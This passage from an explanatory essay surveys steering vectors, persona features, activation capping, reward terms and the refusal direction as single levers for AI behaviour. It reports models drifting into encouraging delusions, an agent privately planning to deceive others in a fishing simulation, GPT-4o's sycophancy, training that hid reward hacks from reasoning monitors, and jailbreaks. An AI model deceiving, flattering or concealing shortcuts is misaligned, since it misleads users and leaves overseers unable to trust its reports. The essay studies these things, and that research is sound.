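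They also tried to find out what kind of text such features come from. They ran one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and blog posts full of irony and mockery. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text these models were trained on, so the documents are only examples of the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

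Fine-tuning on this human writing did not reliably make the models malicious. When the researchers tidied the documents and attached a question to each, at most 4.6% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When they trained on new questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents, up to 11% were misaligned and few were incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the model's role as an assistant rather than teaching it a new one. If so, the form of the training data matters as well as its moral content.

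### The Assistant Axis

A developer could try to keep a model in the character it already has, instead of looking for villains. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped that character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and ghost, they wrote five instructions and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They kept the answers in which the model was playing the role, as judged by another language model, and averaged the activations to get a vector for that role. They computed a default vector the same way from answers the model gave as itself.

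The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default vector *d* and the average of the vectors for the *n* roles that the model fully played:

*v* = *d* − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

A model's position along *v* indicates how much it is acting as its usual self. The axis lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ, so the contrast between the Assistant and other characters seems to be important inside these models. Part of this contrast predates the models' training as assistants. When Lu and colleagues pushed versions without that training towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed sentences as a therapist or consultant would.

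The researchers then tracked the models' positions through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models mostly stayed near their default when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress, as they might to a therapist, or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature. The latest message mattered most, predicting more than half of the variation in the next answer's position.

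Drift can be dangerous. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions about a conscious AI, telling them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The further a model was from the Assistant end after playing a role, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

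### Capping instead of pushing

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every state. Activation capping changes the activations *h* only when their position along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

*h′* = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

The vector *v* has length 1, so *h* · *v* is the position along the axis. Suppose the threshold is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3*v* and raises the position to 5. Despite its name, the method sets a floor on the position, which limits how far the model can drift from its usual character.

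Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their sample of default and role-playing answers, and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. In tests on 1,100 jailbreaks with instructions to play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

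That is a better tradeoff than most steering methods achieve, but the figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best one using the same kinds of test. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% reduction roughly a quarter to a third would still work. The models were also much less capable than frontier models, and none reasoned at length before answering.

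Capping also intervenes more often than one might expect from a method meant for unusual states. *Social Priors* applied the published cap to versions of Qwen3-32B and found that it changed the activations at 32% to 43% of the positions checked in generated text. Further training had already caused most of these versions to drift, so the share might be lower in an unaltered model.

### An axis calibrated in English

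Both the axis and the threshold came from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. Two independent runs in English produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969. The axes for the other 30 languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

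Noise cannot explain the gap between the English and Swahili axes. The axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the true axes were identical, this much noise would lower their measured similarity only to about 0.93.

Similarity was higher for languages with more text on the web. It averaged 0.846 for those with more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites, and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. Yoo and colleagues found the same general trend in Gemma and Llama. They caution that a language model did the translations without human checks, and that a correlation with web text doesn't establish a cause.

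The threshold transferred even less well. In English, the model's average default state lies above the published threshold, so capping would not change it. In all 30 other languages it lies below, generally furthest below in languages with little web text. A developer who used the English threshold worldwide would therefore constantly alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages. The researchers inferred this from the model's internal states and did not measure how capped answers read in the other languages, so how much capping would harm them is unknown. A separate threshold for each language might solve the problem, but developers would have to calibrate and test each one.

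### What a model expects of its users

A model can also become distrustful because of what it has learned about people, without any text telling it to play a bad character. In *Social Priors*, researchers created four sets of about 12,400 documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, about how people use AI. All four sets covered the same 1,625 everyday situations, such as a researcher surveying a field, but each attributed a different motive to most users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimate self-advancement or simply finishing the task. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set, and did this three times.

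The copies trained on exploitative and helpful users are the antisocial and prosocial models from the trust games discussed earlier alongside steering. Each had $10 and saw a record of ten past exchanges. The table adds the original model for comparison.

| Amount sent, out of $10 | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a generous record | $6.21 | about $8.60 | $7.26 |
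| Device with a generous record | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Person with an exploitative record | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Device with an exploitative record | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The original model treated people and devices much alike. The antisocial model's distrust of people makes little financial sense, because the exploitative person and the exploitative device had the same record, so the model had no reason to expect more from the device.

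The prosocial model's behaviour is no better a guide to good judgement. It sent nothing to someone who had returned very little in three exchanges, but sent $4.30 when the record showed ten such exchanges, so it was more generous when there was more evidence of exploitation. Nobody has explained this, and it suggests that the exact amounts depend partly on how the researchers presented the record.

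The distrust carried over to everyday requests. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the others did.

The researchers also placed five agents around a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. The researchers repeated the simulation with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The table shows how many groups still had fish to catch in month 12.

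| Group of five agents | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One antisocial agent was enough to ruin every group. In its first month in every Qwen run, the agent privately planned to mislead the others. In one run, it chose a catch slightly above the agreed limit because the excess could "be easily explained away".

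The result for the prosocial groups is more surprising, since models trained on texts about helpful users did worse at cooperating over a shared resource than groups of the original model. The training may simply have damaged some general ability, as it lowered scores on some benchmarks and caused formatting errors. The Qwen models received extra training to reduce those errors, but OLMo did not.

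OLMo differed from Qwen in other ways too. With no record to go on, antisocial OLMo sent a stranger $1.10, less than the original's $2.30, whereas antisocial training had raised Qwen's transfers to strangers. After an exploitative record, antisocial OLMo also sent more to the device than to the person, but only $3.50 compared with $1.50, and prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.50. The tendency to trust devices over people therefore appeared in both models, but its size and some of the differences between versions were not the same.

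### Is the distrust part of the model's character?

Capping, which was meant to restore the usual Assistant, did not remove the antisocial model's distrust, although it should have if distrust were just another persona. All four kinds of training had moved Qwen away from the Assistant end of the axis, antisocial training furthest, so capping had something to correct. Averaged over a set of trust games, capping lowered the prosocial model's transfers from $5.78 to $5.55 and the antisocial model's from $4.01 to $3.29, which widened the gap between them from $1.77 to $2.26. The antisocial model also still endorsed the claim that most users are exploitative.

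The researchers then compared the two models' internal states with the vectors for individual roles and traits. The difference between the models' states pointed towards "caregiver", "altruist" and "forgiving" at the prosocial end, and "saboteur", "spy" and "callous" at the other. This is the sort of direction one would choose to make a model kinder, but in the earlier steering tests, steering along it barely changed transfers. Moderate steering along a direction for negative emotions also had little effect. The natural gap in transfers between the two models was $1.66, and no persona direction at any layer the researchers tried moved transfers by more than $0.24.

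An interpretability tool can therefore find a direction that accurately describes a moral difference between two models but has little effect on how they behave. The toxic persona feature does affect behavior, and researchers could tell the two cases apart only by steering.

These tests don't rule out every explanation based on character. Capping constrained one direction at eight layers, and some other persona feature might have worked. Training on stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not reproduce the distrust, so gloomy text alone doesn't explain it. Texts about misbehaving AI systems didn't reproduce it either. The distrust seems to have come from what the antisocial texts claimed about people. When only 1% of the training mix was antisocial text, the model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text alone.

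### Does removing a bad character leave good values?

Removing a villainous persona is worthwhile even if it gives the model no new good values, because a model that no longer recommends bank robbery is better than one that does. Most of what people want from an AI system may already be present in its usual character, in which case a persona feature only needs to protect that character.

The tests used for the toxic persona could barely detect a feature that made ordinary GPT-4o kinder or fairer, because the model already gave almost no malicious answers to the 44 prompts. A model can also give few malicious answers without having anything resembling a value. Vetter and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 2 on harmful medical advice, then cut its misaligned answers to general questions from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. The hedging may have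 stopped the model from sounding like a villain, since villains rarely speak that way.

The Assistant Axis has a similar limitation, because it measures distance from the default rather than goodness. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap on this axis would presumably pull both back, so while it would protect the default character from becoming much worse, it might also keep it from becoming much better.

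How much that helps depends on the model's default state. In Qwen3-32B, "generous" is among the five traits whose vectors most resemble that state. But in *Social Priors*, when researchers gave the original Qwen3-32B $10 in a dictator game where any gift would be tripled for the other person, it gave nothing.

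## What happens when prosociality is a single reward term?

Qwen3-32B, which gave a stranger nothing even when the gift would have tripled, might become more generous if developers rewarded it for giving. Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score has several terms, the total for an answer *y* is

*R*(*y*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) + …

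where each *R* is one term, such as accuracy or generosity, and each *w* is its weight.

Unlike adding a steering vector, training on a reward term changes the model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learned after the term is removed and may apply it to prompts that were never scored. Developers also have less control over the mechanism. A steering vector makes a specific change to the activations, whereas a reward only marks some answers as better, and training strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely. If the term rewards large gifts, training might strengthen concern for the recipient or just a habit of offering half. If a judge bases the reward on the model's explanation, training might only make the explanation sound warmer.

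### Rewarding equality

Researchers tried prosocial reward terms on simple simulated agents before they tried them on language models. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They took the formula from two economists, Klaus Schmidt and Ernst Fehr, who was later the senior researcher on the Zurich oxytocin experiment. Fehr and Schmidt had proposed it in 1999 as a model of how people behave in economic games. With two players, the first player's score is

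*U*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> − α · max(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>, 0) − β · max(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>, 0)

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the player's own reward and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the other player's. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these penalties to envy and guilt. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players.

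Suppose two agents hold 10 and 4 units. The richer one is 6 ahead, so with β = 0.6 it scores 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4. If it gives away 3 units, both hold 7 and it scores 7, so it prefers to share. With β = 1.2, it scores only 10 − 1.2 × 6 = 2.8 if it keeps everything. It would rather destroy 6 of its own units than keep them, because both agents would then hold 4 and its score would be 4.

| Richer agent's choice | Units held afterwards | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.6 | Score, β = 1.2 |
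|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 and 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Give away 3 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Destroy 6 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving away one unit lowers the agent's own reward by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so it raises the score when β is above 0.5. Destroying a unit also lowers the agent's reward by 1 but narrows the gap by only 1, so it raises the score when β is above 1. With β = 1.2, sharing still scores higher than destroying, so the agent will destroy units only if it cannot share or has not learned how. A developer who chose 1.2 to be safe could therefore see only sharing in tests, and later find the agent destroying units when sharing is impossible.

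The α term can reward destruction at any positive weight, because the poorer agent always scores higher if the other's surplus disappears. With α = 0.5, an agent with 4 units would even give up one of them to destroy 4 of the other's 10, since its score would rise from 1 to 1.5.

### What the simulated agents did

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula in two video-game worlds with five agents each. In Cleanup, agents eat apples worth 1 point each, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another 50. Agents rewarded only for their own points did badly in both worlds.

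In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to do most of the cleaning, and the group earned much more. It made only a small difference in Harvest. The penalty for being behind did nothing useful in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with this penalty could stop the others from overharvesting by fining them. The group then ate more apples over time but lost a huge number of points to the fines, so a developer who counted only apples would have overestimated the benefit.

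The researchers also built small two-player games. Agents penalized for being ahead gave away their own apples, even though this could only lower their earnings. Agents penalized for being behind pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, even though they gained none themselves.

It is unclear whether either penalty made the agents care about fairness in general. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The penalties seem to have worked largely by punishing selfish acts immediately, long before their real consequences arrived. The agents that disliked being ahead were also easy to exploit, and cooperation could survive only when the group contained many of them.

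The weight is also harder to interpret than the two-player example suggests. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a β that small can have a large effect, because their agents compared running totals of recent rewards, so one apple could count against an agent for many steps. If the total kept 98% of its value at each step, for example, one apple would count 50 times in the long run. For an agent ahead of everyone else, a β of 0.05 would then subtract 2.5 points per apple, more than the apple is worth.

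An alternative is to reward every agent for the group's total, which removes any reason to destroy things. Hughes and colleagues point out that this creates lazy agents, since an agent that does nothing is still rewarded for the others' work.

### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

Nobody can count kindness as exactly as the simulated agents' apples, so developers usually rely on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Its scores are only a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

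In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against a proxy for human judgment. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. This happened with reinforcement learning and also when the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest.

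For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The distance *d* measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants *a* and *b* depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the gold score peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and is back to zero at about 7.4. The ratio between these distances is the same for any positive *a* and *b*, so if the formula holds that far out, a model trained to about 2.7 times the peak distance loses all the gold score it gained.

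Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences, but they have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found that its approval also rose and then fell. The same formula fit the curve well, though a simple quadratic in *d* fit about as well. Models can gain approval by writing longer answers, which judges tend to like, but correcting for length did not prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

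Both studies used a language model in place of human judges, so they show how one measure diverges from another, and human judges' ratings could peak at a different point. In practice, a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when the peak has passed.

One remedy is to keep correcting the reward model during training. *Cooper* (2025) did this and reported less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted). But *Cooper* relied on fixed rules that identify correct answers very accurately, and there is no such rule for whether a gift was kind.

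### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's earlier, simpler explanation, that it had "focused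 too much on short-term feedback".

This can happen even when no signal is faulty. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for approval, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the flattering answer win by 7.2 to 6.4.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of the ones used to decide whether a model can launch measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just rewarded. That feedback could hardly have revealed that users were approving of the wrong answers. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed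 to like it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for flattery, treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new models early.

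GPT-4o's training never relied on a single reward term, so the case doesn't directly test the effects of using one. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. The case does show that one added signal can upset a balance among many, even when each change looks beneficial by itself.

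### Training that hid the shortcuts

Rewards can also suppress the signs of a bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. Google found an example in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Words associated with shortcuts, or reward hacks, became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of a solution that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

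These percentages measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement even though the total number of shortcuts had increased.

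In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the scorer, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in the other run, though two runs are not many. The model need not have planned to conceal anything, since training made sentences about shortcuts less common. A penalty for selfish-sounding reasoning could easily have the same effect, and might produce a model that keeps the money but no longer explains why.

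### Moral rewards that carried over to new situations

Several experiments have had better results. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replaced human feedback with explicit moral rewards, some based on duties and others on the total good produced. They trained a language model on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They report that the rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Anyone can at least read the rules behind these rewards and object to them.

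The other games resembled the one used in training, though, so this was a fairly easy test. *Pedagogical Games* describes a harder one, in which a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. If that result holds up, it is the kind of broad effect people hope to get from a single term. But the effect depended on the choice of game as well as the choice of reward. It appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability.

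*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) uses written dilemmas for which moral theories give different answers. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but will soon be able to again. The utilitarian answer in the data is to kill the soldier, while the answer based on duty or virtue is to refuse. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 supplied these answers. An and Du trained a separate copy of another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each theory on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others.

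An and Du's reward had two parts. The model received 3 points for a choice that fit the theory, lost 1 for a choice that didn't, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also received 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning from a list associated with the theory, up to a limit of 2 points. This limit ensured that vocabulary could not outweigh the decision, because a wrong choice earned at most 1 point and a right one at least 3. But seven listed words still raised the reward for a right choice from 3 points to 5, so the model's use of moral language after training is poor evidence that it understands the theory.

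| Theory rewarded | Score before training | Best score during training | When it peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 | Step 150, the last |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 | Step 75 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 | Before training |

The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, so 0.964 does not mean the model chose the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. Still, the utilitarian training clearly carried over to new dilemmas. The duty-based score fell again after step 75, which An and Du attribute to overfitting or instability, and the virtue score only got worse with training. An and Du also picked each best score using the same 50 test dilemmas, which makes the duty-based result in particular look better than it is.

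Success here means that the model adopted a theory, and many people would not want a model that reliably kills the wounded soldier. The effects of a reward can carry over well to new situations even if the reward was the wrong choice. The effects of rewarding bad answers can also carry over, as happened in the models with a "bad boy" persona.

A cooperative model may also be easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that moral constraints encourage cooperation but can make models more exploitable, as Hughes and colleagues had found with much simpler agents. This isn't inevitable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an agent's choices affect what others learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents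 cooperated with one another and with a player who always cooperates, and defected against one who always defects. The researchers trained eight versions from different random starting points, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

Reward hacking in general may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks.

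### Several criteria instead of one

Commercial developers already combine many rewards. OpenAI's rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. A second term can remove an obvious fault in the first. In the example with 10 and 4 units and β = 1.2, suppose we add a bonus for each unit the two agents hold in total. A bonus of 0.2 per unit raises the score for keeping everything from 2.8 to 5.6 and the score for destroying 6 units from 4 to 5.6, so the two options tie. Any larger bonus makes keeping the units better than destroying them, and sharing still scores higher than both.

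*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) offers some experimental support for combining reward signals. In these games, players with hidden roles try to work out who is on which side and to influence a vote. The paper reports that rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach models to play well, because the final result is a sparse and noisy signal. Adding rewards for reading other players and for influencing them improved the models' play, and human judges found the models more persuasive. But skill at persuading people is not a prosocial value, and a selfish model could use it too.

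*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, by researchers who had earlier proposed explicit moral rewards, lists simplicity and inflexibility among the weaknesses of fixed moral rewards and proposes combining them with reward models learned from people. The Future of Life Institute's profile of Tennant describes a similar mix of moral principles and learning. One of its examples is Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the feedback the model learns from.

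There is little direct evidence that such mixtures give a model better values. They also bring back the problem of weights, as OpenAI discovered. Someone or something still has to judge whether an answer follows a written principle, and if that judge is another model, training can exploit its mistakes as well.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would train copies of one model, each in a different way: with a single generosity term, with several criteria, with written principles, or with none of these. Each method would get the same amount of training and the same effort in choosing its weights. Otherwise the single term might lose only because its weight was badly chosen. The researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and choose the version to test without looking at the test results.

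The tests should include behaviour that no reward measured. An equality score, for instance, is the same for 7 and 7 as for 4 and 4, so researchers would also need to record the total and give the model chances to destroy things. Pairing the model with selfish partners would show whether it is easy to exploit. Honesty, flattery and refusals would need separate tests, judged by people who had no part in producing the reward. Repeating these tests at several points during training would show whether behaviour improves and then declines, as it did in the experiments on over-optimisation.

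Knowing why a trait became more common would help too. A model might become more generous because the generosity term rewarded generosity, or because generous answers tend to be longer and more agreeable and another term rewarded those qualities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to such a change.

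It is harder to tell whether the model values generosity or only its grader's approval. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that trains a model on invented documents about what its grader likes and what others, such as its users, like, then checks whom the model tries to please. They found signs that reinforcement learning moves models towards pleasing the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The same method could test a generosity reward. If a model had learned to care about the people it gives to, it should keep giving after training on documents that say its grader prefers selfish answers.

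## How far does the comparison hold, and what tests does it suggest?

We can learn from oxytocin's record how researchers came to believe too much about a single lever, and whether people working on AI could make the same mistakes. Steering vectors, persona features and reward terms don't work the way a hormone does, so we can't use that record to predict whether any of them will succeed. The comparison is closest for steering because researchers apply a vector for a short time, as they do with a nasal spray, and then compare behaviour with and without it.

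The online commenters objected that a vector can carry far more specific content than a drug, and that the brain has developed along with its own chemical signals. These are strong objections to any claim that steering works like a hormone. They matter less when comparing research on steering with research on oxytocin, because small samples and misleading names cause problems whatever the mechanism.

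### Where the two cases are alike

Both interventions are easy to apply. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck and her co-authors suggest that so many behavioural studies may have followed the 2005 experiment partly because oxytocin is easy to give as a spray. Many of those studies were small or changed the original procedure, so their failures were hard to interpret. Steering needs only an open model and some contrasting prompts. The researchers who steered Llama and Qwen towards altruism each chose their own model, layers, strengths and source of examples, so neither result directly confirms the other.

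Both cases also use a narrow game to represent a broad trait. Oxytocin's moral reputation rested largely on how much money male students sent to strangers, and Llama's altruism vector came from a short prompt about dividing $100. Researchers have to start with something they can measure, though, and Llama's vector did carry over to other games. That is better evidence of a general effect than the Zurich experiment offered, since oxytocin didn't make trustees there return more money.

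Steering studies also produce many results to choose from. Steering a 32-layer model one layer at a time, at five strengths and in five games, gives 800 results. A few will probably look impressive even if the vector does nothing useful, just as a few personality traits will seem to change oxytocin's effect if researchers test enough of them.

Researchers in both fields tend to name a result after the disposition they hoped to find. Zhang and colleagues describe their features as associated with altruism. But of the features that promote words about strategy, they found that 67.4% promoted self-interested words such as "zero" and "minimal", and only 32.6% promoted words about fairness, such as "split" and "equal". The vector may work mainly by weakening a tendency to keep the money, which could still be useful but is less than "altruism" suggests.

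### Where they differ

Researchers who steer a model control exactly how strongly they apply a vector, so if it has no effect, they don't have to wonder whether it reached the model. They may still be wrong about what the vector represents.

Researchers can also compare a model with itself on the same prompt. Kosfeld and colleagues had to compare different men, and their experiment had little statistical power because the men's transfers varied for reasons unrelated to the spray.

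Steering also has larger effects than oxytocin. Oxytocin raised transfers by 1.5 units out of 12 in Zurich, or 12.5% of the money available, and by perhaps 8% in the 2026 experiment on distrustful men. Steering raised Llama's investment by 27% of its money. Chance could easily have produced the Zurich result but is not a plausible explanation for the change in Llama.

The small, noisy first result did the most damage to the oxytocin claim, and it is the problem that steering researchers can most easily avoid. They still face the other problems, because a researcher can be certain that a vector changed a model's answer and still be wrong about whether the model became more generous or whether the change will appear in other situations.

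### One direction that does control a behaviour

Refusal is the best counterexample to scepticism about single levers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each, they found a direction that strongly affected whether the model refused a request. Removing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

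The effect was large, worked both ways, and appeared in models from several developers, and nothing in the oxytocin literature is comparable. However, the developer's standard instructions greatly reduced the effect of removing the direction in Llama-2 models, while they made little difference in Qwen models.

Refusal is probably an unusually good target because it is a narrow, easily recognised behaviour that developers deliberately train into chat models. Generosity is broader and harder to recognise.

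Later research complicates the finding but does not overturn it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many different directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's recognition of harm is separate from its refusal, so it can still register a request as harmful after its refusal has been disabled.

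*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived separate directions from 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or question, including harmful requests, ambiguous questions and tasks beyond its abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

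Joad and colleagues' test shows that steering can control a model strongly without improving its judgement. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly, which made its accuracy 50%. If steering makes the model refuse everything, it handles all the harmful prompts correctly and all the harmless ones wrongly, so its accuracy is still 50%. At the steering strengths they report, the model refused nearly all prompts of both kinds. A generosity vector that worked as well as the refusal direction might likewise make a model give more to everyone, including people who were cheating it.

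*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning partly counteracts attempts to steer refusal, unless the model can rewrite the reasoning while steering is active. Because both the reasoning and the activations influence the final answer, Llama's altruism vector may not work as well in a model that reasons first.

### Why 1,000 answers can be worth only 33

A model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information. Collecting 1,000 answers is easier than recruiting 30 students for a laboratory study, but it does not fully solve the problem of small studies.

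Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.3. This means that 30% of the total variation comes from differences between prompts. With *n* answers in total, *m* per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative about the average is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

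The effective sample size here is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 33. If the answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 1.2 points for 1,000 independent answers.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
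| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

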